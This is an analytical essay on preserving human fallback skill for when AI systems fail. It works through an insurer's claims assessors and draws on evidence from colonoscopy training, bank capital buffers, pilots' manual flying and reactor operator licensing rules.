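Training with AI doesn't have to weaken people's ability to work without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six young Polish doctors, three trained with AI and three without. Each then performed 1,000 colonoscopies without AI. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%.

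Each group had only three doctors, so the difference could be due to the individual doctors rather than their training. The AI-trained doctors took about nine minutes to inspect the bowel as they withdrew the camera, compared with eight for the others. Orzeszko and colleagues think, plausibly, that the AI's frequent alerts had taught these doctors to look more carefully, although inspection times were missing for 38% of patients.

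*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which combines five randomised trials, found that inexperienced doctors do better with AI. According to the paper, the most important question for future research is how using AI affects their later work without it.

Some programmers also say they have learned new skills with AI's help, according to *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), which surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't test the developers without AI.

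These results are consistent if the effect on skill depends on which part of the task the AI takes over. The colonoscopy AI pointed something out and the trainee still had to look and decide, whereas the coding assistant could do the whole exercise. An insurer could therefore have new assessors decide each claim before they see the AI's answer, and then explain any disagreement. Singh and colleagues list this among methods some institutions already use. Others require people to handle a minimum number of cases alone before they get access to AI.

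For the insurer, the extra time might be modest. If each of the three new assessors spent one day a week settling ten simple claims without AI, together they would take about 30 of the 5,000 weekly claims from the AI. In a year of 46 working weeks, each would settle 460 claims by hand. Only a test could show whether that is enough practice.

### Deferring to the AI and losing track of the work

An assessor who is able to spot a bad claim may still approve it because the AI approved it. Researchers call this automation bias. The nurses who kept trusting false monitor readings in the simulated ward show how it might look. In studies that Sánchez reviewed, people reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and wrong advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works.

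Automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to an AI, does little harm in a complete outage because there is no AI to defer to. A test with the AI switched off can't detect this bias, so the insurer should measure it separately. If staff defer too much when the AI is on, the insurer shouldn't lower its estimate of what they can do in an outage for that reason.

People can also lose track of current work. Gan and Gan point out that earlier automation researchers distinguished awareness of the present situation from practised skill. None of the colonoscopy or programming studies measured whether people lost this awareness. Each colonoscopy began with a new patient, and each programmer started a new task.

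Claims work is less tidy, because at any moment the AI will have left some claims half finished. It may have asked one customer for photographs, booked a plumber for another, and paid a third customer for two nights in a hotel. Suppose there are 200 such claims when the AI stops, and an assessor needs ten minutes to work out what has happened on each. That is more than 33 hours of work, or over an hour for each of the 30 assessors, before they settle any claims.

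More training wouldn't save much of that hour. A short log in which the AI records each promise and payment might save most of it, if staff can read the log while the AI is off. This delay counts as changeover time in the calculation because it happens once, at the start of the outage, and doesn't grow with the time since the last test.

### The survival rate

A tester can count less of a measured skill the longer ago the test was, because the skill may have faded since. In the same way, a lender that accepts £100,000 of bonds as security might lend only £90,000 against them, because their price could fall before the lender can sell them.

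Gan and Gan model skill loss with a survival rate, the share of a skill that remains after one period without enough practice. In their hypothetical example, people keep 90% per period, so they have 81% (90% of 90%) after two periods and 73% after three. In general, if the survival rate is *q* and *n* such periods have passed since the skill was tested, the share left is *qⁿ*.

The table applies this to the insurer over six months, assuming that staff get no practice and that their speed and their ability to spot errors fade at the same rate. The share of errors caught is calculated for staff who wrongly flag 5% of clean claims, as before.

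| Time since the test | Skill left | Claims a day by hand | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 300 | 50% |
| 6 months | 90% | 270 | 47% |
| 12 months | 81% | 243 | 44% |
| 18 months | 73% | 219 | 41% |

Within a year, the insurer could no longer decide all 250 urgent claims on the day they arrived, although its last test had indicated that it could.

The share of errors caught falls more slowly than the skill does because the 73% survival rate applies only to the part of the squared d′ score that comes from training. That part falls from 2.46 at the time of the test to 1.79 after 18 months. Adding back the 0.25 that untrained people would score gives 2.04, or a d′ of about 1.43. Multiplying the original 50% catch rate by 73% would give 36% and exaggerate the loss.

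The survival rate greatly affects how many claims staff could settle. If they kept 95% of their speed over each six-month period, they could still settle 257 claims a day after 18 months, enough for the urgent ones. If they kept 80%, they could settle only 154.

The discount shouldn't apply to new assessors who can't yet settle a claim alone, because they have no skill to discount and count as zero. If other assessors practise, the tester adds back whatever the practice is worth. A new test replaces the estimate with a measurement and also gives staff some practice.

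### Measuring the rate instead of borrowing one

The insurer has no record of how much skill its assessors have lost in the past, and the studies above can't provide one. A lender, by contrast, can look up how far bond prices have fallen.

Colonoscopy detection rates don't really measure how much skill survives, because they also depend on the patients and on how much time doctors have. The Polish doctors' detection rate after AI arrived was 79% of what it had been before. The experienced Norwegians kept 96% of theirs. If the insurer applied these figures to its 300 claims a day, the first would leave 237, too few for the urgent ones, and the second would leave 288, which would seem quite safe. The periods without AI also differed between the two groups, and the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

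The studies of programmers and students measured how much people learned, so they can't show how much skill an experienced person keeps. The accounting case gives no rate of skill loss, and the older research on unused skills doesn't cover people who spend their days checking an AI's work. None of these studies tested office staff repeatedly over months of working with AI. Singh and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling, but those impressions don't measure how fast skills decline.

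Gan and Gan therefore recommend that organisations measure skill loss in their own staff. The insurer would test its assessors without AI, record how much they practised over the following months, and test them again on new claims. Comparing those who practised a lot with those who hardly practised would show how fast the skill fades and how much practice helps.

If staff lost 10% of their trained skill in six months, their squared d′ score would fall by only about 0.25, while its standard error in the 200-claim test described earlier is about 0.8. To detect that loss, the insurer would need to use many more claims, combine the results of many assessors, or wait longer between tests. If it waited 18 months and found that staff had 73% of their skill left, it could infer that they kept 90% of it in each six-month period, assuming a steady rate of loss.

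Chance would also lead a simple analysis to overestimate how fast the skill fades, because an assessor's first score is partly luck and so predicts the second less well. Gan and Gan suggest splitting each test into two halves and using one half to correct for the luck in the other.

Until the insurer has its own figures, it can try several survival rates and check whether its plan still works at the low ones. It can also test more often, since estimating current skill from a three-month-old result takes much less guesswork than estimating it from a two-year-old one.

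## Setting the size of the reserve and the rules for using it

Once the insurer knows how fast its assessors lose skill, it can work out how much skill they should have at the start. Assessors who just meet the required standard on the day the AI fails may fall below it before anyone can train more people. They therefore need a margin above the standard, and Gan and Gan give a formula for its size.

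Sizing the reserve starts with a detection floor, the minimum share of errors that people must catch while the AI is unavailable. Suppose the insurer sets its floor at 90%, with no more than 5% of clean claims wrongly flagged. On the scale used earlier for trained skill (the part of squared d′ that comes from training), meeting both requirements takes a score of 8.31. Its assessors score 2.46 and catch half the errors, so they fall well short even before the insurer adds a margin.

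### Skill that lasts until new training counts

The formula has three inputs:

- *K* is the trained skill needed to meet the floor
- *q* is the survival rate per period
- *L* is the training lag, the number of periods between starting to train people and their being useful

Suppose the AI fails today and the firm starts training people at once. The training takes effect *L* periods from now. Until then, the firm has only its existing skill and keeps a share *q* of it each period. By the last period before the training takes effect, a starting stock *S* has shrunk *L* − 1 times, to *S* × *qᴸ⁻¹*. This must be at least *K*, so *S* must be at least *K* / *qᴸ⁻¹*.

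In Gan and Gan's example, *K* is 1, *q* is 0.9 and *L* is 4. A firm that starts with 1 has 0.9 after one period, then 0.81, then 0.729, so it falls below its floor on three of the four dates. A firm that starts with 1 / 0.729, or 1.372, still has 1 on the last date.

The insurer counts in six-month periods and needs four of them, or two years, to train an assessor. If its assessors keep 90% of their skill per period, they need 8.31 / 0.729, or about 11.4, on the day the AI fails. The table shows the equivalent in errors caught.

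| Time since the AI failed | Errors caught, starting at 8.31 | Errors caught, starting at 11.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 96% |
| 6 months | 87% | 94% |
| 12 months | 84% | 92% |
| 18 months | 81% | 90% |

To be sure of catching 90% of errors throughout, the assessors have to catch about 96% on the first day.

The same arithmetic applies to speed if speed fades at the same rate. To settle 250 urgent claims a day after 18 months, the insurer's staff would have to settle 343 a day at the start, but they can settle only 300.

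The margin matters only in a long outage. In the ten-day switch-off, skills don't have time to fade, so 8.31 is enough. The formula also assumes that working by hand during the outage doesn't keep people in practice. That is too pessimistic for urgent claims, since assessors who settle them by hand every day for 18 months will probably improve. The assumption is more realistic for rare cases, such as a factory fire, which might come up twice a year.

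The insurer can use the same calculation for the gap between tests. If it tests its assessors every 18 months and they get no practice in between, they need to score 11.4 in one test to still be at 8.31 just before the next. If it tests them every six months, they need only 9.2.

The answer is very sensitive to the survival rate, which the insurer doesn't yet know. If assessors kept 80% of their skill per period instead of 90%, they would need 16.2 at the start and would have to catch about 99% of errors on the first day, which no training programme is likely to achieve. Even at 80%, cutting the training lag from two years to one would reduce the starting figure to 10.4. A firm that is unsure how fast skills fade may therefore do better to speed up training than to build a huge reserve.

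### Training already under way

The insurer can hold less skill if some trainees are already partway through their training. For each date before new training could count, Gan and Gan's full formula subtracts what these trainees will be contributing by then and works back to the skill that existing staff need at the start. The requirement is the largest of these amounts.

Suppose the insurer is already running a course that will add 1 unit of skill six months after the AI fails. By month 18, that unit will have shrunk to 0.81. Existing staff must supply the other 7.5 units, so they need 10.3 units at the start (7.5 / 0.729). The table compares this with other courses.

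| Training already under way when the AI fails | Skill needed at the start |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4 |
| Adds 1 unit after 6 months | 10.3 |
| Adds 5 units after 18 months | 10.3 |
| Adds 0.83 units every 6 months | 8.3 |

The course that adds 5 units helps no more than the one that adds 1, because it comes too late for the 12-month date. The steady programme removes the need for a margin, since it replaces the 10% that staff lose in each period. So a firm that always has a few people in training can hold a smaller reserve than one that starts training only after a failure. But the firm should count only training that would continue during an outage. If the insurer would move its trainees and their teachers onto urgent claims, it can't count on the course finishing on time.

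The insurer could also lower *K* by letting assessors flag more claims. At a 10% false-alarm rate, catching 90% of errors requires a skill of 6.3 instead of 8.31. With second checks, the staff would have to make about 291 assessments a day, just within their limit of 300. At a 20% rate, the required skill falls to 4.26, but the staff would have to make 314 assessments a day, which is over the limit. The airport officers in the baggage study gained less from flagging more bags than the theory predicts, so the insurer should test the change before relying on it.

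### Why a better tool can leave a weaker reserve

A firm with no required minimum would have to decide for itself how much skill to keep. Gan and Gan simulate three organisations that differ only in how good their automated checking tool is. Each pays for its own practice and training and bears the full harm from every error it misses. Each chooses the mix of practice and training that costs it least in the long run, taking into account that unused skill fades. The figures below are from this simulation and don't describe real organisations.

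| Checking tool | Manual practice kept | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | 1 period later | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best tool catches almost all errors until the tool fails. Its staff then catch 21.5% of errors, compared with the 12.6% that untrained people would catch.

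This happens because a very good tool leaves few errors for skilled people to find. Suppose an organisation trains complete beginners to a skill of 1. By the model's formulas, they and the weakest tool would together catch about 115 more errors per 1,000 than before. With the best tool they would catch only two more, because it finds nearly all of them anyway. If the tool failed, the trained people would catch about 173 more errors per 1,000 than they would have without training. But in the simulation, a working tool has only a 3% chance of being down in the next period, so the organisation gives that benefit little weight. It therefore cuts back on skill, and it cuts manual practice first because a small amount of training costs less.

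The organisations with better tools recover most of the lost ground because they start rebuilding at once. But training in the simulation takes effect in the next period, much faster than the insurer's two years. Even so, the organisation with the best tool is still six percentage points behind after ten periods, which would be five years if a period lasted six months.

The result depends on people and the tool doing partly the same job, so that more of one makes the other less useful. Gan and Gan prove that this holds in their model if the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3% or the tool catches at least half the errors without trained staff. But some tools make expertise more valuable. An AI that picks out unusual clauses in a commercial policy might be most useful to an assessor who knows what they mean, so an insurer with such a tool might want more experienced assessors.

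Singh and colleagues instead model a firm that needs human skill when AI falls short, but loses output now by keeping people involved if they are slower or less accurate than the AI. Gan and Gan point out that if skill matters only when the AI fails, improving the AI's performance when it works doesn't in itself make the skill less valuable. Singh and colleagues also argue that workers care about the skills a job gives them, so a firm might keep people involved to attract and retain them, which could partly offset the temptation to let skills decline.

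*The Institutional Window* (2026) arrives at a related problem, which it calls the reliability paradox. In its basic model, people learn only from cases that the AI gets wrong, so a more reliable AI gives them less to learn from. To keep their skill constant, they have to work on at least this share of cases themselves:

minimum share = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the share of cases in which the AI fails, φ is how fast people learn and γ is how fast they forget. If people learn and forget at the same rate, they must handle 67% of cases when the AI fails in 50% of them, 91% when it fails in 10%, and 99% when it fails in 1%. The paper's figure for radiology is more than 90%.

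A firm would have little reason to use AI if people still had to do about nine tenths of the work. The figure is this high because the basic model assumes that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. The paper also considers what happens if checking a correct answer builds some skill. If it builds half as much as an AI mistake does, the 91% falls to 65%. If it builds just as much, the share is 50% however reliable the AI is, and the paradox disappears. An assessor surely gets some practice from working through an ordinary burst-pipe case, so the basic model probably overstates the share of work people need to do.

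### A floor or the lowest expected cost

In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best tool misses 8.8% of errors on average, including during interruptions, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest tool. During interruptions alone, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. The organisation with the best tool has made no mistake by its own standard, but whether this result is acceptable depends on whether the aim is to do well on average or to stay above some minimum even when the tool is down.

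A floor on skill can be fairly cheap. Gan and Gan consider one that requires each organisation always to have enough skill to catch at least 50% of errors without its tool. It adds nothing to costs for organisations using the two weaker tools, because they would keep that much skill anyway. With the best tool, it raises the cost per period from 0.701 to 0.807 (in arbitrary units), or about 15%. A firm that upgraded to the best tool from the middle one, which costs 1.203, could therefore meet the floor and still cut its costs by a third.

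A stricter floor requires more skill. Catching 99% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate takes a skill of 15.5, nearly twice the skill needed to catch 90%. For a 99% floor, adding a second checking tool or delaying the decision is likely to be cheaper than more training.

Some invented figures illustrate the insurer's own choice. A ten-day switch-off brings 2,500 urgent claims, of which 200 contain errors. Training raises the share of errors that staff catch from 50% to 90%, so they miss 20 instead of 100. If a missed error costs £2,000 on average, the training saves £160,000 per switch-off. The training costs £50,000 a year, so it is worth the money if the insurer expects a switch-off every two years, when it saves £80,000 a year, but not if it expects one every five years, when it saves only £32,000 a year.

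Few firms know whether they will lose their AI every two years or every five. They don't need to know this to set a floor, because it applies whenever a failure happens. A floor also works better if errors are more common during failures. Fraudsters who discover that the insurer's AI is off may well send in more false claims that week, and a plan based on average conditions would leave too few skilled people to deal with them. Under the floor, staff would still be skilled enough to catch 90% of the false claims they checked, although more would get through in total.

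A firm that minimises expected cost also needs to know how long failures last. An AI that is down for a fifth of the time might fail for one working day each week or for ten weeks in a row each year. Gan and Gan compare random failures with failures that tend to persist. When failures are random, a first unit of skill is worth 2.46 to the organisation whether or not the tool is working. When they persist, it is worth 1.98 while the tool works and 4.38 once it has failed. Long outages therefore give a firm less reason to train people beforehand and much more reason to train them once the tool has failed, when the training may come too late.

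A floor is better for the insurer's urgent claims, because good average performance doesn't help a family wrongly refused a place to sleep. For routine claims, where the insurer can correct mistakes later, minimising expected cost seems reasonable.

### Bank buffers that banks avoided using

An insurer that starts an outage with a skill of 11.4 may have only 8.31 left after 18 months, and the margin is there to allow for that decline. If a regulator required 11.4 at all times, the insurer could never use the margin, and nervous managers would want to hold more than 11.4. Bank regulators have had a similar problem with capital.

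Regulators want banks to run down their capital buffers in a crisis and keep lending. But a bank that does so faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses, and it may worry about how investors will react. When the Covid-19 pandemic began in 2020, regulators encouraged banks to use their buffers, but many banks seem to have protected them instead.

The clearest evidence comes from *Caution do not cross*, a study of 376 euro-area banks by Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues. About a quarter of the banks entered the pandemic with capital no more than 2.6 percentage points above the level at which the limits begin. These banks cut their lending to companies by about 3.5% relative to the others. The study compared loans to the same company from both kinds of bank, so the gap doesn't simply reflect companies wanting to borrow less. Companies that had depended on the banks closer to the limits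 borrowed about 2.5% less than other companies and cut their workforces by almost 1% more.

Other evidence is less clear. The Basel Committee sets international bank rules. Its *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022) describes a US study by Berróspide and colleagues in which banks with less spare capital were 4.6 percentage points more likely to end a lending relationship. Another, by Duncan and colleagues, found no link between US banks' buffers and their lending. The Committee found a link in its own data from 20 countries and territories, but the link was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for other differences between banks. Governments also supported borrowers so generously that most banks never came near their buffers.

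Banks sometimes use their buffers, but seldom by choice. The Basel Committee asked supervisors about cases since 2017 and heard of only 26 banks, most of which had suffered losses or other setbacks. Half of them used their buffers for more than eight and a half months.

Liquidity buffers, which human fallback capacity resembles more closely, were also hard to use. Supervisors in a few places told the Committee that in March 2020 banks had acted defensively to keep their liquid assets above the usual requirement. This reluctance did little harm because central banks soon supplied plenty of cash, but nobody could supply the insurer with 30 trained assessors so quickly.

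Victoria Saporta of the Bank of England warned that a buffer banks don't want to use "has little value in helping firms to absorb shocks" (quoted in Jones, 2021). According to the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026), banks and others attributed this reluctance to the limits on dividends, the views of investors and rating agencies, the caution of banks' own boards, and uncertainty about how soon regulators would want the buffer rebuilt.

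Lowering the requirement seems to work better than asking banks to go below it. When the Bank of England released its countercyclical buffer during the pandemic, UK banks whose requirements fell most tightened their lending less. *Creditable capital* (2023), a Bank of England working paper that used mortgage records, found that such cuts were among the most effective policies because they dealt with several of banks' worries at once.

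### When managers hesitate to use people

Managers at the insurer may be just as reluctant to use their human reserve. As soon as they switch off the AI, 700 claims a day join the queue, and they have to explain the backlog to customers and the board. If the AI turns out to have been working properly, they will look foolish. If they wait while the AI is making mistakes, the harm may go unnoticed for weeks, and people may never trace it to the delay.

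Many organisations don't seem ready to make this decision quickly. ISACA, a professional body for people who work in IT audit, security and related fields, polled more than 3,400 of them (*AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape*, 2026). Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. When asked how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% didn't know, and 32% believed they could do it within an hour. The poll measures only what these people know, and some of their colleagues may know more. It also doesn't cover whether managers would be willing to stop the AI, and deciding to stop it could take longer than stopping it.

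The insurer can make the decision easier by comparing, in advance, the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a delay. A false alarm that takes the AI offline for one day leaves a backlog of 700 claims, which takes three and a half working days to clear. If managers spend three days looking for proof while the AI gets 5% of decisions wrong, it makes 150 bad decisions. If the board agrees beforehand that the delay is worse, managers can stop the AI when errors reach the limit, without proving the cause first. The board should also promise not to punish anyone for a reasonable false alarm.

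If regulators treat every switch to manual work as a failure, firms will avoid switching, much as banks avoid using their buffers. Regulators could instead say in advance that a firm may run a slower service for a stated time, as long as it meets its limits for urgent cases.

### Tired people make a smaller reserve

Overtime is the obvious way to get more from a small team. If the insurer's 30 assessors each worked ten hours a day instead of eight, they could settle 375 claims a day instead of 300, provided they kept the same pace.

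Research on hospital staff suggests that they would also make more mistakes. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession*, a review of the evidence, describes an experiment by Landrigan and colleagues with junior doctors in critical care. Serious errors were 35.9% more common among those on a traditional schedule with very long shifts than among those on shorter hours. The review also covers a study by Rogers and colleagues, in which nurses who worked overtime had about twice the odds of making at least one error.

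Some of the newer evidence is weaker. *Associations of Insomnia, Fatigue, and Overtime Work With Self‐Reported Medication Errors* surveyed 213 nurses and found that those who had recently worked overtime reported more medication errors. But the survey relied on self-reports from a single point in time, and busy wards might cause both the overtime and the errors, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from tiredness.

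People can stay careful through long spells of checking. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* examined experts reading breast scans in ordinary clinical practice, where they set their own pace and took breaks when they liked. The longer they worked, the more accurate they were overall and the fewer false alarms they raised. This is a reason to question rules that limit how long a reader may work without stopping. But the study only covers time within a session, so it doesn't show the effect of working ten-hour days for two weeks.

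The insurer should therefore let assessors choose their own pace and breaks, and be much more careful about overtime. It needs no overtime in the ten-day switch-off, since the extra 75 claims a day would be routine. If a storm brought 350 urgent claims a day, a few days of overtime would be better than leaving 50 families a day without an answer. The insurer could give those assessors time off as soon as the number of claims fell.

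### A deadline for rebuilding

Banks are more willing to use a buffer if they know they won't have to refill it quickly. In July 2020, the European Central Bank (ECB 2020) promised that banks could stay below their full capital buffers until at least the end of 2022, and said it wouldn't ask them to start rebuilding before their capital had reached its lowest point. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Statement on enhancing the usability and releasability of capital buffers* (2026) takes a similar approach for large UK banks. After releasing a buffer in a crisis, the authority, part of the Bank of England, would name a period in which it expected no increase. Rebuilding might then take several years.

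Rebuilding a buffer too quickly can do damage. A bank, for example, may restore its capital ratio by lending less. The Basel Committee compared US banks that fell just below an important capital threshold between 2008 and 2010 with banks that stayed just above it. Those that fell below lent less for a long time afterwards, perhaps to get back above the threshold and stay there. The insurer would face a similar problem after its ten-day switch-off, when it would have 7,000 claims waiting and need 35 working days to clear them. If a regulator demanded a fully trained reserve within a month, the insurer would have to take assessors away from customers who had already waited too long.

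But a human reserve shouldn't stay depleted for years, as a bank's buffer may. The AI could fail again the week after it comes back, and waiting doesn't restore skills that nobody is practising. The deadline for rebuilding the reserve should also depend on what the outage has used up. Tired assessors may need only a week or two of normal hours and some leave. The complaints and difficult cases they put aside may take a couple of months to clear. Their manual skills may need no rebuilding after ten days of practice, but the insurer should test them once the backlog has gone, and no later than three months after the outage.

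Replacing people takes much longer. Suppose five of the 30 assessors resign after an exhausting fortnight. The remaining 25 can settle 250 claims a day by hand, just enough for the urgent ones on an ordinary day. Training new assessors takes two years and can't be shortened much. A sensible rule would give the insurer those two years, but require it to start hiring at once and to find another way to cover a bad day in the meantime. It could borrow trained staff or settle simple urgent claims by fixed rules.

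## Keeping manual skill in practice: aviation and nuclear power

The insurer's reserve will last longer if its assessors keep practising, but the insurer has to decide how much and what kind of practice they need. Airlines and nuclear power stations have dealt with this problem for decades. Both employ people who spend much of their time watching automatic systems and must be able to take over from them.

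### Taking over from the autopilot

Several systems help fly a modern airliner. The autopilot moves the controls and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight management computer stores the route and calculates when to turn, climb and descend, while the flight director shows the pilot how to steer. Manual reversion means returning to flying by hand after some or all of these systems fail or the pilots switch them off. (Engineers also use the term more narrowly, for moving the control surfaces by muscle power after the hydraulics fail.) If the flight director is also unavailable, pilots have to read speed, height and direction from separate instruments and decide for themselves how to steer.

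An autopilot depends on sensors, so it may hand control back to the pilots just when the readings have become unreliable. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. The speed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall despite repeated warnings. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

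French accident investigators concluded in 2012 that the failure had completely surprised the crew. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues cite the crash as a prominent sign of weak manual flying. But the crew also had to work out what was wrong, which takes a different skill from holding an aircraft steady.

### Hand control lasts better than the thinking

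In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested the two skills separately. They put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a NASA simulator and took away different parts of the automation. A copilot working for the researchers carried out orders but gave no advice.

The pilots' manual control skills were mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, but switching these off during the descent to the airport made no statistically significant difference to how well the pilots kept to their course, height and speed. They had more trouble keeping to their speed when they had to break off a landing and climb away.

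The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight management computer. They had all learned to find their way by radio beacons, but none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the equipment. After that, four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, three went below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot made no such errors. Casner and colleagues think they still knew how to work the equipment but failed to keep checking the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

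The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments and then introduced three faults.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who found the cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height reading lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their assigned height |
| Heading reading was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their assigned heading |
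| All speed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close enough to a stall to set off the warning |

The speed fault resembled the one on flight 447. At the first stall warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half of the pilots went on to set off the warning at least four times. The pilots were experienced and knew they were in an experiment, so the confusion on flight 447 was probably not peculiar to that crew. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures.

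The pilots' attention may also have mattered. When asked what they were thinking about, which happened about every two minutes, they said their minds were off the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Following the computer's work closely may preserve the skill, but people who concentrate well may also simply be better navigators.

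The study involved only 16 volunteers and had no earlier scores for them, so it can't show how much skill anyone had lost. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that did measure a change. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand control had held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly.

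For an insurance assessor, hand control might be like filling in the forms and issuing a payment. Navigation is more like knowing which document to ask for next, or noticing that a repair estimate doesn't match the photographs. If assessors practise on claims that the AI has already sorted and summarised, they may exercise only the easier part. Similarly, Casner and colleagues think that pilots who move the controls themselves but follow the flight director probably don't get enough practice to keep their instrument reading sharp.

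### Recent practice and total experience

Airlines commonly describe a pilot's experience in flying hours. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) tested whether hours predict manual skill. In a simulator, 66 pilots from one airline flew a Boeing 737 in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. None had failed the routine licence check just beforehand, but examiners rated 22% of them noticeably weaker than the rest and still tolerable.

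Total flying hours had no statistically significant link with any measure of performance. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month, from none to ten, kept a steadier speed during the approach, with a correlation of 0.44 after allowing for total hours. Recent practice therefore accounted for about a fifth of the remaining variation in how steadily pilots kept their speed. Its links with other aspects of their flying were weaker or absent.

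In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on an approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who land less often, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying hours or time since flight school. Because pilots' schedules largely determine how often they land, the comparison partly avoids the possibility that better pilots choose to fly by hand more often.

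The smaller study, by Haslbeck and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, who are junior to captains.

| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Strayed outside the licensing limits | 7 of 27 | 2 of 30 |

The captains had more than four times the experience but were more likely to stray too far from the correct path. They were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, and their latest simulator sessions had focused on decision-making rather than hand flying. Differences in practice may therefore explain only part of the gap in performance.

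These results are less reassuring about hand control than those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only fairly large errors, such as a speed more than 10 knots off. Their pilots were also volunteers, and confident pilots may be more willing to sign up for such a test. The airline in the smaller German study scheduled nearly all of its pilots to take part.

Firms shouldn't rely on staff to judge their own skill. In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills* (2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. Haslbeck and colleagues report that pilots in Gillen's research had overrated their own flying. If the insurer has to pick assessors for an outage, it should therefore look at their test results and how many claims they have recently settled by hand before considering their years of service or confidence.

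### Encouraging pilots to fly by hand

In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to build manual flying into ordinary flights and training because it had seen an increase in handling errors. Later that year, a working group of government and industry experts recommended giving pilots opportunities to practise. Its co-chair, the airline captain David McKenney, said in *Maintaining basic skills while managing change* that skills pilots once thought of as typical had become "basic or reversionary".

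Three years later, the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation, who audits the FAA, looked at the results of the FAA's encouragement of manual flying. As Gan and Gan recount, the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand, and it was poorly placed to find out how often they flew that way.

The United States does have a narrow binding minimum. Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. They could meet this rule while the autopilot did almost everything in between, including the navigation that gave the 747 pilots so much trouble.

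Regulators have since done more about training than about everyday practice. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings and to recover from a full stall. In Europe, new airline pilots have had to take a course in recovering from extreme positions since December 2019. In 2022, the FAA issued non-binding guidance that supports manual flying on ordinary flights. None of these measures sets a minimum number of hours of hand flying on such flights.

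Encouragement alone leaves the choice to each pilot, and pilots told Ebbatson that manual flying was a "catch 22". Switching the automation off adds work and could let the aircraft stray outside its limits, but leaving it on lets their skills fade. The insurer's assessors would face a milder version of this choice whenever they were busy, and most would probably leave the AI on. The insurer should therefore schedule the practice. It can also avoid the FAA's blind spot, because its claims system can record who settled each claim and whether the AI was on.

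### Minimum shifts and an annual test for reactor operators

The rules for US reactor operators are much stricter. *Conditions of licenses*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires operators at a power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each calendar quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts, before they can work alone again.

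Ordinary shifts rarely include an emergency, so the rules also require tests and training. Operators must pass an operating test every year and a written exam in each training cycle, which lasts up to two years. The training rules in eCFR list 27 manoeuvres and faults, and operators must practise those that apply to their plant. They practise some every year, such as loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, such as a fault in an automatic control system. They can use a simulator for anything they don't do at the plant. Operators whose evaluations clearly show they need more training join an accelerated programme.

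The insurer could adapt each part of this system, as in the invented example below.

| Rule for reactor operators | What it guards against | The insurer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shifts each quarter | Losing touch with the work | Each assessor settles 20 claims a quarter without AI |
| 40 supervised hours after a lapse | Returning out of practice | An assessor who misses the minimum works by hand under supervision for a week |
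| Annual operating test | Putting in the hours without keeping the skill | Each assessor takes a test with planted errors once a year |
| Practice for rare events | Meeting a serious fault for the first time in a real emergency | Assessors practise on factory fires, floods and new kinds of fraud |

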